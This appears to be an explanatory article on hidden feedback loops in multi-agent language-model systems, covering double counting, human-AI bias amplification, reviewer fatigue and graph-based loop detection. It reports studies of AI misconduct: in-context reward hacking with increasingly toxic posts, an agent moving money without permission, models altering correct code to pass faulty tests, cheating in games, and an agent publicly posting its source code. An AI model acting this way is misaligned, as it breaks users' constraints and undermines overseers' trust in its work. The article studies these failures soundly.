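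Engineers have long known this fault in sensor networks, where they call it data incest or double counting. One station sends its estimate to a second, which merges it with its own estimate and sends back the result. When the first station uses that result, it counts its own measurement twice. *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (Hamdi and Krishnamurthy, 2013) gives an example with restaurant reviews. A customer posts a poor rating, which influences a second customer to post one too. The first customer takes this as confirmation and posts another poor rating. The paper's model has a separate node for each person at each time, like the unrolled graph. Its algorithm removes the double counting exactly, but only for certain patterns of communication, and the administrator has to know who saw which reviews.

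Many real cases fall between a copy and an independent source. The blog may have called the mine. If k sources have normally distributed errors of equal size, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, together they are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent sources. At ρ = 0.5, two sources are worth 1.33, and no number of them is ever worth more than 2. Bara tested the consequences with a small language model that estimated a fictional company's revenue from short memos. A formula then pooled the estimates as if they were independent and gave a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. With one estimate it did so 94.0% of the time, but with 32 estimates from the same memo only 26.3% of the time. A formula that accounted for the shared memo never fell below 85%.

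### Whether models discount copies

A formula did the pooling in those tests, but in a RAG system a language model weighs the sources itself. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested four models on 80 false claims about invented people, with news reports as the only evidence. The table gives the share of claims each model accepted as true.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies, with a note that they share one source | Three reports in different words |
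|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The two small models treated copies as confirmation, although ten copies had less effect than three. Part of the effect came from the variety of outlets, since Llama accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from one outlet. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note completely, and its increase from one report to three copies was not statistically significant. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that most models discount exact repetitions.

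Rewritten copies are harder to handle. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every claim that came in three different wordings, and still accepted 36% when a note identified the reports as rewrites of one story. Metales and colleagues also used a text-similarity detector that linked 18.9% of 200,000 news articles to a near-copy at another outlet, but when three language models each reworded 200 articles, it missed all 600 rewrites. An agent's output usually comes back reworded because another model or a person has summarized it, so tests with exact copies probably understate the problem.

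A model can recognize that two documents share a source and still fail to use that fact. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, gave GPT-5.5 publications from medical trials. When asked which of two papers came from a separate trial, the model was right in all ten calls for each of three topics. But when asked in separate calls to weigh the evidence, it counted a second paper from the same trial as independent support in all five calls for each topic. On two further topics, telling it to group the papers by trial reduced this error from four calls in five to none.

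However, telling a model to count each source only once can make its estimates worse. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) built artificial cases whose right answer can be computed exactly. When reports under one source label had independent errors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction perfectly, and their estimates became worse because they discarded real evidence. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction hurt when the reports were independent and helped when they were copies. The right discount therefore depends on how closely the reports are related. Shao and colleagues stated that relationship in the prompt, but a web search does not reveal it.

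### Loops through actions in the world

A system can also change its own later input by acting, for example by posting a message or moving money. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones, Jagadeesan and Steinhardt, 2024) is an influential early account of this. Reward hacking means scoring well on an objective in a way that its author did not want. Researchers had mostly studied it in training, which changes the model, but in the in-context form only the model's input changes.

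The paper's main example is an agent whose job is to increase engagement on Twitter. It retrieves its earlier posts, makes them more controversial and posts again, and the next round starts from the more controversial version. Engagement rises and so does toxicity, although nobody asked for toxic posts. Pan and colleagues call this output refinement, because the loop keeps revising a piece of text. In policy refinement, the agent instead changes how it approaches the task. For example, an agent trying to pay an invoice gets an insufficient-funds error and moves money from another account without permission.

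Both experiments used simulated environments and the models of the time. In the posting experiment, toxicity and engagement both rose over successive rounds. In the other, agents that kept running into errors took more actions that broke the user's implicit constraints. The first post or payment attempt could look harmless, so a test that stopped there would have missed the harm. But simulated audiences and tools are weak evidence of how large the effect would be on a real platform.

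Later studies find related behaviour in newer models, though they do not repeat the posting experiment. *COBALT* (2026) gave models feedback from incorrect software tests and found that even the latest models often changed correct programs to satisfy the tests. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, play text-based games. Agents that kept their memory from one game to the next tended to cheat again once they had started. Instructions to obey the rules reduced cheating but did not eliminate it.

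The same problem can arise without an outside audience. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes in-context reward hacking in systems where one model both writes and judges its drafts. The copper system would be vulnerable to this if its writer and checker used the same model and the checker's verdicts fed into later drafts.

### The nine-day exchange

Two agents can form a loop just by replying to each other. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week study in which twenty researchers tried to make agents misbehave. The agents had persistent memory, email and Discord chat accounts. Two of the agents, Ash and Flux, used the model Kimi K2.5.

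A researcher who owned neither agent told Ash and Flux to act as relays, with each responding to the other's messages with its thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and had used about 60,000 tokens (pieces of words) when the researchers wrote it up. The agents moved from their opening question to designing a protocol for coordinating, and Flux set up a scheduled job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

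The case shows that agents may keep a loop going once it exists. It is little evidence of how often loops arise by accident, since the instruction asked for one. Shapira and colleagues later found that a user had been prompting the agents every few messages in an earlier incident that had looked like an accidental endless loop. In another attempt, a researcher asked Ash to keep checking its files until nothing changed, and Ash stopped after about three minutes.

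The loop was still hidden from the agents' owner because a stranger's chat message had created it. It also used few tokens, averaging at most about 6,700 a day.

The researchers also saw a brief loop involving only one agent. They asked Ash to compare notes with Flux, and Flux mistook its own earlier Discord messages for those of a second copy of itself. It began posting its source code publicly so that it and the supposed copy could compare code. Ash correctly explained the mistake but did not step in, and Flux ended the conversation after about six minutes.

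## Loops through people

If a person reads a system's output and then does anything that affects what an agent reads later, that person is part of a loop. The declared graph omits this path if it ends where the person receives the result.

### Four ways to close a loop

Suppose an editor approves each copper briefing before it goes to a group of traders. These people can close a loop in at least four ways:

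- A trader reads that a mine may close and asks which other mines are at risk. The collector then searches for closures, and the next answer takes the first claim for granted.
- A trader pastes the briefing into a different agent, which writes a market summary, and saves the summary in a folder that the collector searches. Neither system logs the copying.
- The editor approves a briefing, and the system keeps it as an example for the writer to imitate. The editor's corrections can enter a memory in the same way.
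- The briefing predicts a price rise, so the traders buy copper. The price goes up, and next week the collector reports the rise, which seems to confirm the prediction.

People who ask an AI follow-up questions can be misled even if every answer is true. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) examines AI systems that select examples to fit the user's hypothesis, so the user rarely sees anything that could refute it. In its experiment, people tried to work out a rule behind some numbers. The 105 who used a GPT model with its default behaviour became slightly more confident between the first and third rounds, by 5.4 points on average.

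Approval is easy to overlook because a diagram shows it as an exit:

```
collector → writer → checker → editor → traders
```

But if the writer later sees approved briefings as examples, the influence graph also contains this path:

```
writer → checker → editor → approved examples → writer
```

The editor's decision ends one run and selects part of the input for later runs. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes the same cycle in data labelling, where people check labels that an AI system suggests, and the checked labels then train later systems. A mistake that the editor misses may do more harm than one in an unreviewed draft, because the system now treats it as an example of good work.

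### An error that returns through memory and questions

An assistant's wrong answer can affect its next answer through its memory or through the user's next question. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, measured these paths separately. In their causal model, each round r of a conversation has a question Q^r, a memory M^r that the assistant has before it answers, and an answer A^r. The paths are:

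Memory path: A^{r−1} → M^r → A^r

Question path: A^{r−1} → Q^r → A^r

The old memory and the previous question also affect the new memory. This is an unrolled graph.

The researchers constructed 144 dialogues of 15 rounds each, about facts such as a user's preferences, plans and routines. In round 3, they replaced the assistant's answer with a correct version or a wrong one, as similar as possible apart from a single claim. They could give one version to the program that updates the memory and the other to the program that produces the next question. This two-by-two design gave four counterfactual histories for each dialogue:

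| | Next question follows the correct answer | Next question follows the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Memory stores the correct answer | No error | Question path only |
| Memory stores the wrong answer | Memory path only | Both paths |

Each history then developed independently for the remaining 12 rounds. A path's effect is how much more often the error appears in that path's history than in the history with no error.

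No people took part in these conversations. A language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, wrote the follow-up questions, and two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and OLMo3-7B-Instruct, gave the answers.

When the error entered by both paths, it raised the share of wrong answers in the next round by 58 percentage points for the Qwen model and 64 for OLMo. Twelve rounds later, the effect had fallen to 4 and 7 points. However, an error that had disappeared from ordinary answers could still come back when the researchers asked about the fact directly. The memory path had the stronger and longer-lasting effect. The question path mattered mainly when later questions returned to the subject. The combined effect of both paths was usually no larger than the sum of their separate effects, and often smaller, perhaps because one path was enough to produce the error.

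The decay also depended on the type of memory. The error gradually faded in a memory that the model rewrote after every round, but stayed in one that kept each exchange as a separate record.

Xiao and colleagues then tried to repair the Qwen model's dialogues just before the third round after the error. In this table, the remaining effect is the average increase in wrong answers to direct questions from that round on, compared with the history without the error.

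| What they restored | Remaining effect | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.178 | – |
| Questions and earlier dialogue | 0.129 | 27.5% |
| Memory | 0.053 | 70.2% |
| Both | 0.003 | 98.3% |

The design favours the memory path, because the researchers kept only dialogues in which the wrong answer had entered the memory (125 for Qwen and 120 for OLMo). The success of the joint repair is also unsurprising, since the repair puts the assistant almost exactly where it would have been without the error. Nobody could do this with a real user, who may still believe a false claim and ask about it again after an engineer deletes it from the assistant's memory and the chat. A real user might also notice the mistake and correct it. The experiment therefore shows how to separate the two paths, but provides little evidence about their relative strength when people write the questions.

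### Biases that grow between people and AI

Some experiments have put real people in the path. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In the main one, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each set was on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" slightly too often. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these judgements. Then 50 new people did the task and saw the network's answer after each judgement. For comparison, the researchers also ran the same chain with 50 people in place of the network.

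| Share of "more sad" answers | Chain with AI | Chain with people only |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| Network or people who learned from the first group | 65.3% | 54.8% |
| New group, before seeing others' answers | 49.9% | 50.6% |
| New group, while seeing others' answers | 56.3% | 51.5% |

In the last block of trials with the AI, the new group's share reached 61.4%. People made these judgements before seeing the network's answer for that set, so they had learned the bias and were not just copying. They also trusted the AI more than other people, changing their answer 33% of the time when it disagreed with them, compared with 11% when another person did. Those who believed the AI was a person still picked up some of its bias, but less.

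The growth came from the network. The first group's judgements were 63% accurate, and when labels are that noisy, a network can improve its predictions by favouring the more common answer. In a test with random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", the network answered "more sad" every time. When the labels were nearly correct but had the same 3-point tilt, the network's bias stayed at 3 points. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), a study of models whose outputs enter later training data, similarly finds that feedback tends to be stable when models behave like samplers, which roughly means reproducing the proportions in their data instead of always choosing the most likely answer.

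People, by contrast, took on only part of the AI's bias. This was clearer in a second experiment, in which 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots went from left to right. An algorithm that overestimated by 25 points raised people's estimates by about 2 points. In a longer follow-up with 50 people, their bias reached 5 points. An accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points.

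In Glickman and Sharot's face experiment, a bias of 3 points in one group led to a bias of 11 points in the next. These figures don't give a loop gain, because they did not close the loop by training a second network on the second group's answers. Glickman and Sharot also did not measure how long the bias lasted.

Other experiments confirm that people can keep an AI's bias after the AI is gone. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, found this with a simulated medical task, and Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, repeated it in experiments with 175, 198 and 243 people. Participants classified tissue samples by whether dark or light cells predominated, while a simulated AI gave wrong advice on one type of sample. Then the researchers switched it off. The third experiment included a group that never had the AI's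 help. These are the error rates on the type of sample that the AI got wrong:

| Group | First phase (AI on for assisted groups) | Second phase (AI off for everyone) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4% | 6% |
| AI | 35% | 24% |
| AI, with a warning that AI can make mistakes | 32% | 15% |

The warning seems to have helped people recover afterwards, but it made no significant difference while the AI was on. Most participants weren't medical experts and the disease was fictitious, but the task was easy enough that they could have ignored the bad advice. The experiment replicates the transfer of bias from AI to people, but doesn't test whether the bias grows over further rounds.

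A person can be a store in the influence graph. If the editor has read newsletter-based briefings for two months, emptying the notes file does not change what the editor thinks a normal briefing looks like.

People can make a loop stronger or weaker, depending on the setting. Hardy, Thompson and colleagues (2023) found in *Resampling reduces bias amplification in experimental social networks* that human-only networks can also amplify bias, although the human chain in the face experiment did not. By contrast, *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites a story-rewriting experiment in which groups of AI agents lost diversity, while mixed groups of people and AI balanced diversity and creativity better.

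### Predictive policing

Long before language-model agents, people closed loops by acting on a computer's advice. Predictive policing software uses past crime records to recommend where to send patrols. Officers record the crimes they find there, and these records feed the next prediction.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two areas. Each ball stands for a recorded crime, and its colour shows the area. Every day, a ball is drawn at random and put back, and the officer goes to the area it shows. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. Suppose the chance of finding a crime on a visit is 10% in area A and 11% in area B. To match the crime rates, the officer should spend 52.4% of the time in B. But Ensign and colleagues prove that in the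 long run the officer goes only to B, because crimes are recorded only where the officer goes.

Residents' crime reports are outside evidence, because they reach the police wherever the officer goes. If these reports match the true crime rates and count as much as the officer's own findings, the paper's formula puts the officer in B 53.6% of the time. So in this idealized case, independent evidence removes nearly all of the distortion. The researchers also simulated PredPol, a commercial product, with data from Oakland. But its predictions still seemed prone to runaway feedback, even when the data included many residents' reports.

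The paper also offers a correction. If the software sends the officer to A on 90% of days, it should discard 90% of the crimes the officer finds in A and 10% of those found in B. The remaining records then reflect the crime rates instead of the patrol schedule. With this change to its inputs, PredPol's simulated predictions fluctuated around the correct values. The correction requires knowing how often the system's own advice determined where the data came from.

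A decision can also change the outcome, as when traders push up the price. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates a recommender system in which each positive decision raises the chance of a positive outcome by 20%, and each negative decision lowers it by the same amount. The model started out unbiased. As it retrained on these outcomes, its predictions drifted about 0.2 from the true values (on a scale from 0 to 1) and then stayed there, so this kind of loop can cause a lasting error that doesn't keep growing.

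### When human approval breaks a loop

A common safeguard is to have a person approve each output. Vicente and Matute note that the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. A reviewer can break a loop by stopping an error before it reaches a store, but must be able to recognize the error without relying on the system.

In the copper system, an editor who compares the briefing with a metal exchange's official prices has evidence from outside the loop. If the editor mainly checks whether the briefing agrees with previous ones, a false claim that has appeared for several weeks will pass easily, and approval then puts it back into the examples.

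It makes a difference whether people form their own judgment before or after seeing an AI's advice. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers to three groups and analysed the results of 218. Participants read about classroom situations and chose a plan and a reason for it. One group recorded its own choice before seeing the AI's advice, another saw the advice first, and the third had no AI. Half of the advice was deliberately misleading.

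| Result | Own judgement first | AI advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading advice completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Correct, with good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |

With misleading advice, people who judged first did about as well as those without AI, and people who saw the advice first did worse. With good advice, the difference between judging first and seeing the advice first was not statistically significant, but the study was too imprecise to rule out that judging first made people slightly less accurate. All participants came from one university, and "correct" meant agreement with a panel of experts. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) likewise found that incorrect AI support affected people's judgements about defendants in simulated criminal cases.

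Forming a judgment before seeing an output keeps that output from influencing the reviewer, but earlier outputs still might. Yan's participants saw a new situation each time, whereas an editor who writes down an expected copper price before opening the briefing may be remembering last week's. Vicente and Matute's results suggest that this kind of influence can persist even after a short exposure.

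Reviewers miss mistakes that are hard to see, even when they have good evidence. Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures, supposedly extracted by an AI system, against tables from company reports. The tables and rules were on the screen. Reviewers caught 82% of spelling errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules. People with a favourable view of AI accepted more wrong figures, and a bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference. Reviewers also rejected fewer figures when rejecting one meant entering the correct figure.

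An error that a loop has reinforced is probably more like the rule-based mistakes than the spelling errors. Each figure from the newsletter may look normal, and no single briefing shows that nearly all of them come from one place. Large errors don't necessarily attract more attention. In an experiment in *Putting a human in the loop* (2024), people supervised an algorithm's estimates of other people's performance. They adjusted 60% of the estimates with large errors and 64% of those with smaller ones.

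Reviewers who face many requests may stop reading them closely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone does not prove carelessness. A test described on the site Hyrax provides stronger evidence. People blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was arguing for replacing manual approval with that classifier. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that people review more carefully when they have fewer and larger decisions to make.

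A reviewer doesn't have to catch everything to keep errors from multiplying. If each error would lead to g new errors in the next run, and a reviewer stops a share c of errors before they reach the store, the number becomes

g × (1 − c)

Suppose g is 1.2. A reviewer who catches 17% of errors lowers it to just under 1, so the errors very slowly die out. If the reviewer gets tired and catches only 5%, g falls only to 1.14 and the errors multiply. The value of g is invented, and catch rates for dangerous commands may not carry over to false claims. The formula also assumes c stays the same from run to run. If the reviewer learns from the system's output what a correct briefing looks like, c falls as the error spreads.

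A second reviewer helps less than it seems if both reviewers start from the same output. Beck and colleagues point out that agreement between reviewers can overstate quality when the same AI suggestions have influenced all of them. Two editors who read the briefing every week may agree because they have both learned from it. A second editor who doesn't read the briefings and checks a few figures against the exchange's prices would add evidence from outside the loop.

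## The case for checking the graph before it runs

Shared memory, published documents and people close loops in different ways, but in each case one part of the system writes something that another part later reads. A builder who lists every read and write can search the list for loops before the system starts. The builder can then remove a loop by changing the design, while a team that finds the same loop months later may have to clean up stored lessons, old trajectories and copies on other people's websites.

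The search also covers loops that a short test would miss, because even a loop that takes weeks to close is in the graph from the start. If the search finds nothing, no loop exists through the listed channels, however long the system runs. (Whether anybody can list every channel is a separate question.)

### What frameworks check today

Several agent frameworks already look for cycles when the builder compiles a workflow, but only among declared edges. Dev Leader's *NDLRMAF016* documents such a rule for the Needlr toolkit. The analyzer tries to put the agents in topological order and reports an error if an edge leads back to an earlier agent. In its example, a planner hands work to a reviewer, the reviewer to a coder, and the coder back to the planner. If the coder instead saved a file that the planner read in the next run, the analyzer would miss the loop.

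Microsoft's *Workflow Builder & Execution* lists four checks for its Agent Framework: message types, whether every step is reachable from the start, whether each step is properly set up, and duplicate or invalid edges. None of them covers shared state, although the framework also lets steps read and change the same data without sending each other messages.

The declared graph may not even show which agents receive which messages. In AutoGen, another Microsoft framework, the graph controls only the order in which agents act. By default, every agent receives every message, according to Microsoft's *GraphFlow (Workflows)*. Builders can limit what each agent receives with filters, which define a separate "message graph". A search for loops of influence has to start from that graph.

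*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a more thorough tool. It extracts the workflow graph from code written for any of four frameworks and runs six structural checks, such as whether every reachable step can reach an exit. The graph's nodes can be tools or people, but there is no node type for a store. In 27 small test cases, the extracted nodes and edges matched a manual annotation exactly. The tool was less reliable at identifying people, because in one framework it recognizes a human step only if the step's name contains "human".

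The study shows how searching a graph can catch faults that running the system misses. Xavier and colleagues tested 15 safety policies on 18 workflows, both by following every path in the graph and by simulating ten random runs of each workflow. The graph search also found a missing human review that none of the random runs happened to encounter. The researchers wrote the workflows themselves, so the result doesn't show how common such faults are in practice.

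### How to find the loops

To cover hidden loops, a builder can extend the declared graph as follows:

- Add a node for every store, tool and person.
- For each write, add an edge from the writer to whatever it writes to.
- For each read, add an edge from whatever holds the information to the reader.
- Compute the strongly connected components of the result.

A strongly connected component is a set of nodes that can all reach one another along the arrows, and that is as large as possible. An edge lies on a cycle exactly when both of its ends are in the same component. If an edge runs from u to v within a component, some path leads from v back to u and completes the cycle. A hidden loop therefore exists exactly when one of the added edges has both ends in the same component.

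This test lets the builder ignore deliberate loops. Like Strands Agents, the smaller framework described in Spice's *Graph Validation* permits such loops if the builder sets an option. They seem to be common, since *VERA* (2026), a paper on revoking permissions in agent workflows, found cycles in 29 of the 47 graphs it extracted from open-source projects. A tool that reported every cycle would make the hidden ones hard to find among deliberate retries.

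Suppose the copper system has the notes store, an editor, and a file of approved briefings that the writer imitates. It also reads official exchange prices and saves each briefing in an archive that nobody opens:

```
declared edges:  collector → writer → checker → editor
notes:           checker → notes store → collector
examples:        editor → approved examples → writer
other:           exchange prices → collector
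                 checker → archive
```

Following the arrows forward from the collector leads to every node except the exchange prices, and following them backward leads to every node except the archive. The other six nodes (the collector, writer, checker, editor, notes store and approved examples) can all reach one another, so they form one component. The archive and the prices are outside it because no agent reads the archive and nothing in the system changes the prices. If the builder adds the traders, whose purchases can move the price, the prices join the component too.

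Repeating this from every node would be slow on a large graph. Tarjan's algorithm, published in 1972, finds all components in one pass. It numbers the nodes in the order it visits them and keeps track of how far back each one can reach. When a node can't reach any unfinished node with a lower number, that node and the unfinished nodes visited after it form a component. The algorithm handles each node and edge a fixed number of times, so the running time is proportional to

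|V| + |E|

the number of nodes plus the number of edges. In practice this is negligible. Xavier and colleagues ran their structural checks on an artificial graph with 5,000 nodes and 10,713 edges in about 105 milliseconds, so a team could run a similar check every time somebody changes the code.

### Which edge to cut

The component in the copper system contains two loops:

```
collector → writer → checker → notes store → collector
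writer → checker → editor → approved examples → writer
```

Removing the edge from the writer to the checker would break both loops, but the drafts would then go unchecked. The builder has to cut an added edge in each loop instead, which is always possible when the declared graph is acyclic.

The builder can break the notes loop by cutting either the checker's write or the collector's read. Cutting the read is usually better because people can still consult the notes. The builder then runs the search again. The collector and the notes store are no longer in the component, but the writer, checker, editor and approved examples still form one. Once the writer stops reading the approved examples, every component is a single node and no loop is left.

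Finding the smallest set of cuts is hard for large graphs (the problem is NP-hard), but a computer can try every combination for a dozen nodes. The smallest set may not be the best one, because a cut can remove useful information. Without the notes, the collector no longer gets a warning when a website is out of date. A script that looks up when each site last changed could supply that warning without using the checker's output.

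### IAL-Scan

Searching for components also works on real code. Hou and colleagues used it in IAL-Scan, the scanner that looks for agents that may never stop. IAL-Scan works in five steps.

IAL-Scan first translates each project into a common representation called Agent IR, which lists model calls, tool calls, loops, changes to stored state, and limits. This is necessary because a framework can start an agent without a visible call in the code, for example through a tool the builder registered elsewhere. It has rules for eight frameworks, so two projects that do the same thing in different ways look alike in Agent IR.

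IAL-Scan uses these facts to build a loop dependence graph. The nodes are the parts of the code that control repetition, make costly calls or add to stored state. The edges include ordinary program flow, hand-offs between agents, tool use and retries. IAL-Scan then computes the graph's strongly connected components and keeps those that an agent can reach and that either repeat something costly or make stored state grow.

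The fourth step looks for a limit that covers the whole feedback path. A cap on the number of turns in an inner conversation doesn't help if an outer loop keeps restarting that conversation. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count as a limit either. Limits are difficult to recognize because builders set them in many ways. *λ_A* (2026), which presents a checker for agent configurations, identified six alternative ways of ending a run in 663 configurations from GitHub. Finally, a language model reads the relevant code for each ambiguous case and can discard the case, but can't add new ones.

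The search produced 340 candidates in 264 of the 6,549 repositories, and the language model reduced these to the 74 reports. Of the 68 failures that reviewers confirmed, 17 came from retries without a limit, 16 from repeated tool calls, and 14 from conversations between agents. In one of NVIDIA's sample assistants, an empty answer from the model triggers a corrective prompt and another attempt, with no limit on how often this can happen. In all six false alarms, the loop had a limit that the scanner missed, such as a framework's default setting.

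Hou and colleagues also gave the 264 projects to Codex, a coding agent, with the same underlying model and a limit of three minutes per project. Codex found 50 of the 68 failures and used about 34 times as many tokens as IAL-Scan. The comparison favours IAL-Scan because IAL-Scan had already found all 68 failures. It still suggests that asking a capable model to read the whole codebase is not an efficient substitute for building the graph.

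The number of failures IAL-Scan misses is only an estimate. A review of 239 places flagged by Codex or a simpler language-model method, but not by IAL-Scan, found seven real failures. By that count, IAL-Scan caught 68 of 75 known cases, or 91%. But the review covered only projects in which IAL-Scan already had a candidate, and nobody searched the other 6,285 projects for missed cases. Results also vary between runs because of the language model. In two repetitions, the reports covered 64 and 60 of the 68 failures.

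Unbounded execution is only part of the problem, and IAL-Scan would presumably pass the copper system. A scanner for hidden loops could reuse much of its method, but it would also have to detect when two agents use the same store. This may not be visible in the code if, for example, the model chooses the file name at run time.

### Execution lineage

A runtime can also prevent undeclared reads, so that nobody has to search for them. *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs* (Rosen and Rosen, 2026) proposes such a design, called execution lineage. Each node in an acyclic graph produces an artifact, which is a saved piece of model-written work such as a table of evidence or a plan. The runtime lets a node read only the artifacts of nodes that have a declared edge into it.

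Each node v has an identity, which the runtime calculates as

k_v = h(σ_v, x_v, {k_u : u ∈ pred(v)})

Here σ_v is the node's specification, x_v is the set of its inputs, pred(v) is the set of nodes with an edge into v, and h is a hash function that turns this information into a short code. If the identity hasn't changed, the runtime reuses the saved artifact unchanged. Otherwise, it reruns the node and everything that depends on it.

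The formula rules out cycles within the graph, because calculating the identity of a node on a cycle would require that same identity as an input. The copper system's notes would therefore have to enter each run as a fixed input, in the version saved the week before. The loop across runs would still exist, but engineers could trace it, because every new note would change the collector's identity and they could rerun the same week with the old notes to compare the results.

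Rosen and Rosen tested the design on a memo about whether a health system should expand its telehealth services. GPT-5.2 updated the memo after two changes, three times under each condition. The first change concerned staff recruitment and had no bearing on the memo. The second added a requirement that the expansion not increase costs in its first year.

| Result | Model rewrites the memo | Same, but told what changed | Execution lineage |
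|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant change: memo left exactly as it was | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Irrelevant change: recruitment material got into the memo | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Irrelevant change: input tokens | 11,655 | 11,694 | 382 |
| Relevant change: new condition in the memo | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Relevant change: consistency of memo and supporting artifacts | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
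| Relevant change: time | 38.7 s | 31.1 s | 73.6 s |

The results for the irrelevant change follow almost directly from the design. In the runtime's graph, recruitment did not lead to the memo, so changing it did not trigger a rewrite. The other two conditions had no such graph. Rosen and Rosen acknowledge that they are comparing whole systems and that the graph has to be correct. They tested only one subject and one model. They also suggest that small inconsistencies might build up over many revisions, but they did not measure this. The experiment supports declared dependencies as a way to contain changes, but it doesn't test whether they prevent hidden loops, because no store carried output from one run to the next.

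Both authors work at ThruWire, which has a commercial interest in the result. ThruWire's *Multiplayer Harness for Agents and Humans* promotes a product in which people and agents build a graph of linked documents. When one document changes, the product regenerates those that depend on it.

### When one store connects everything

Shared stores can make the search report far too much. Suppose five agents work in a chain and all read and write one shared folder. The folder and the five agents form a single component, and all ten reads and writes lie on a loop. The builder learns only that every agent may affect every other, regardless of what the agents actually keep in the folder.

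Many of the reported loops may not exist. Imagine that the copper team keeps three things in its folder: a list of approved sources that a person maintains, the collector's raw figures, and the finished briefings. The collector reads the list and saves the figures. The checker reads the figures and saves the briefings, which no agent opens again. With one node for the folder, the search finds this loop:

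```
collector → folder → checker → folder → collector
```

With a node for each kind of file, the loop disappears:

```
source list → collector → raw figures → checker → briefings
```

False alarms matter because somebody has to review them. Of IAL-Scan's 340 candidates, 272 were not confirmed as failures, and a language model could discard most of those by reading the code. Reading the code may not be enough when agents share a folder, because it might show only that an agent can open the folder, not which files it reads.

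### Namespaces, permissions and snapshots

The natural remedy is to divide the store into namespaces, named parts that the builder treats as separate nodes. Some frameworks already support this. In a Microsoft code sample, one workflow step saves a file's text to shared state under the scope "FileContent". A name alone doesn't stop another agent from reading the text, so the namespaces also need permissions. MemClaw, the shared memory service described in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, controls which agents may read each memory. If the collector has no permission to read the briefings, the builder can leave out that edge with some confidence.

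Stores can be divided further. *Intermediate Artifacts as First-Class Citizens* (Rosen and Rosen, 2026) proposes giving every saved artifact a record of its scope, the artifacts it depends on, and whether a newer version has replaced it. Each artifact could then be its own node, which would remove most false alarms caused by treating a whole store as one node.

More nodes mean more declarations to keep up to date, and a forgotten declaration can hide a real loop. Restricting access also keeps useful information from agents. Some loops remain however finely the builder divides the store. For example, if the collector needs the checker's notes, and those notes depend on what the collector found, the builder has to accept the loop or remove one of the two dependencies.

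Snapshots separate reads from writes in time. Before each run, the system copies the store, and every agent reads from the copy for the whole run. New writes go to the live store, so no agent can see them until the next run. This breaks loops that would close through the store within a run, like the one between the analyst and the summarizer who edited one shared file. It doesn't break the copper loop, because next week's snapshot contains this week's note:

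```
store₁ → agents in run 2 → store₂ → agents in run 3
```

To break loops across runs as well, the team could exclude all agent-written data from the snapshot or start each run with an empty store. Either way, the agents can no longer learn from earlier runs through that store. Microsoft warns that sharing state between separate executions of a workflow can cause unexpected behaviour and corrupt data, and explains how to isolate each execution.

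Snapshots can also leave agents with outdated information. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, gives the example of an agent that reads a travel date of 14 June and starts to draft a flight booking. While it is working, the user changes the date to 21 June, and the agent books the wrong day. Before an agent acts, the system must also check that the values the agent read are still current, and repeat the work if they are not.

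In Khan's tests with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, snapshots with such a check used about 8% more tokens on one of three workloads, with no clear increase on the others. Locking the data, which makes other agents wait, raised token use to as much as 1.6 times the original with GPT-4o and 2.3 times with Claude. These tests covered agents working at the same time, not feedback, so they give only a rough idea of how many extra tokens it would take to break loops this way.

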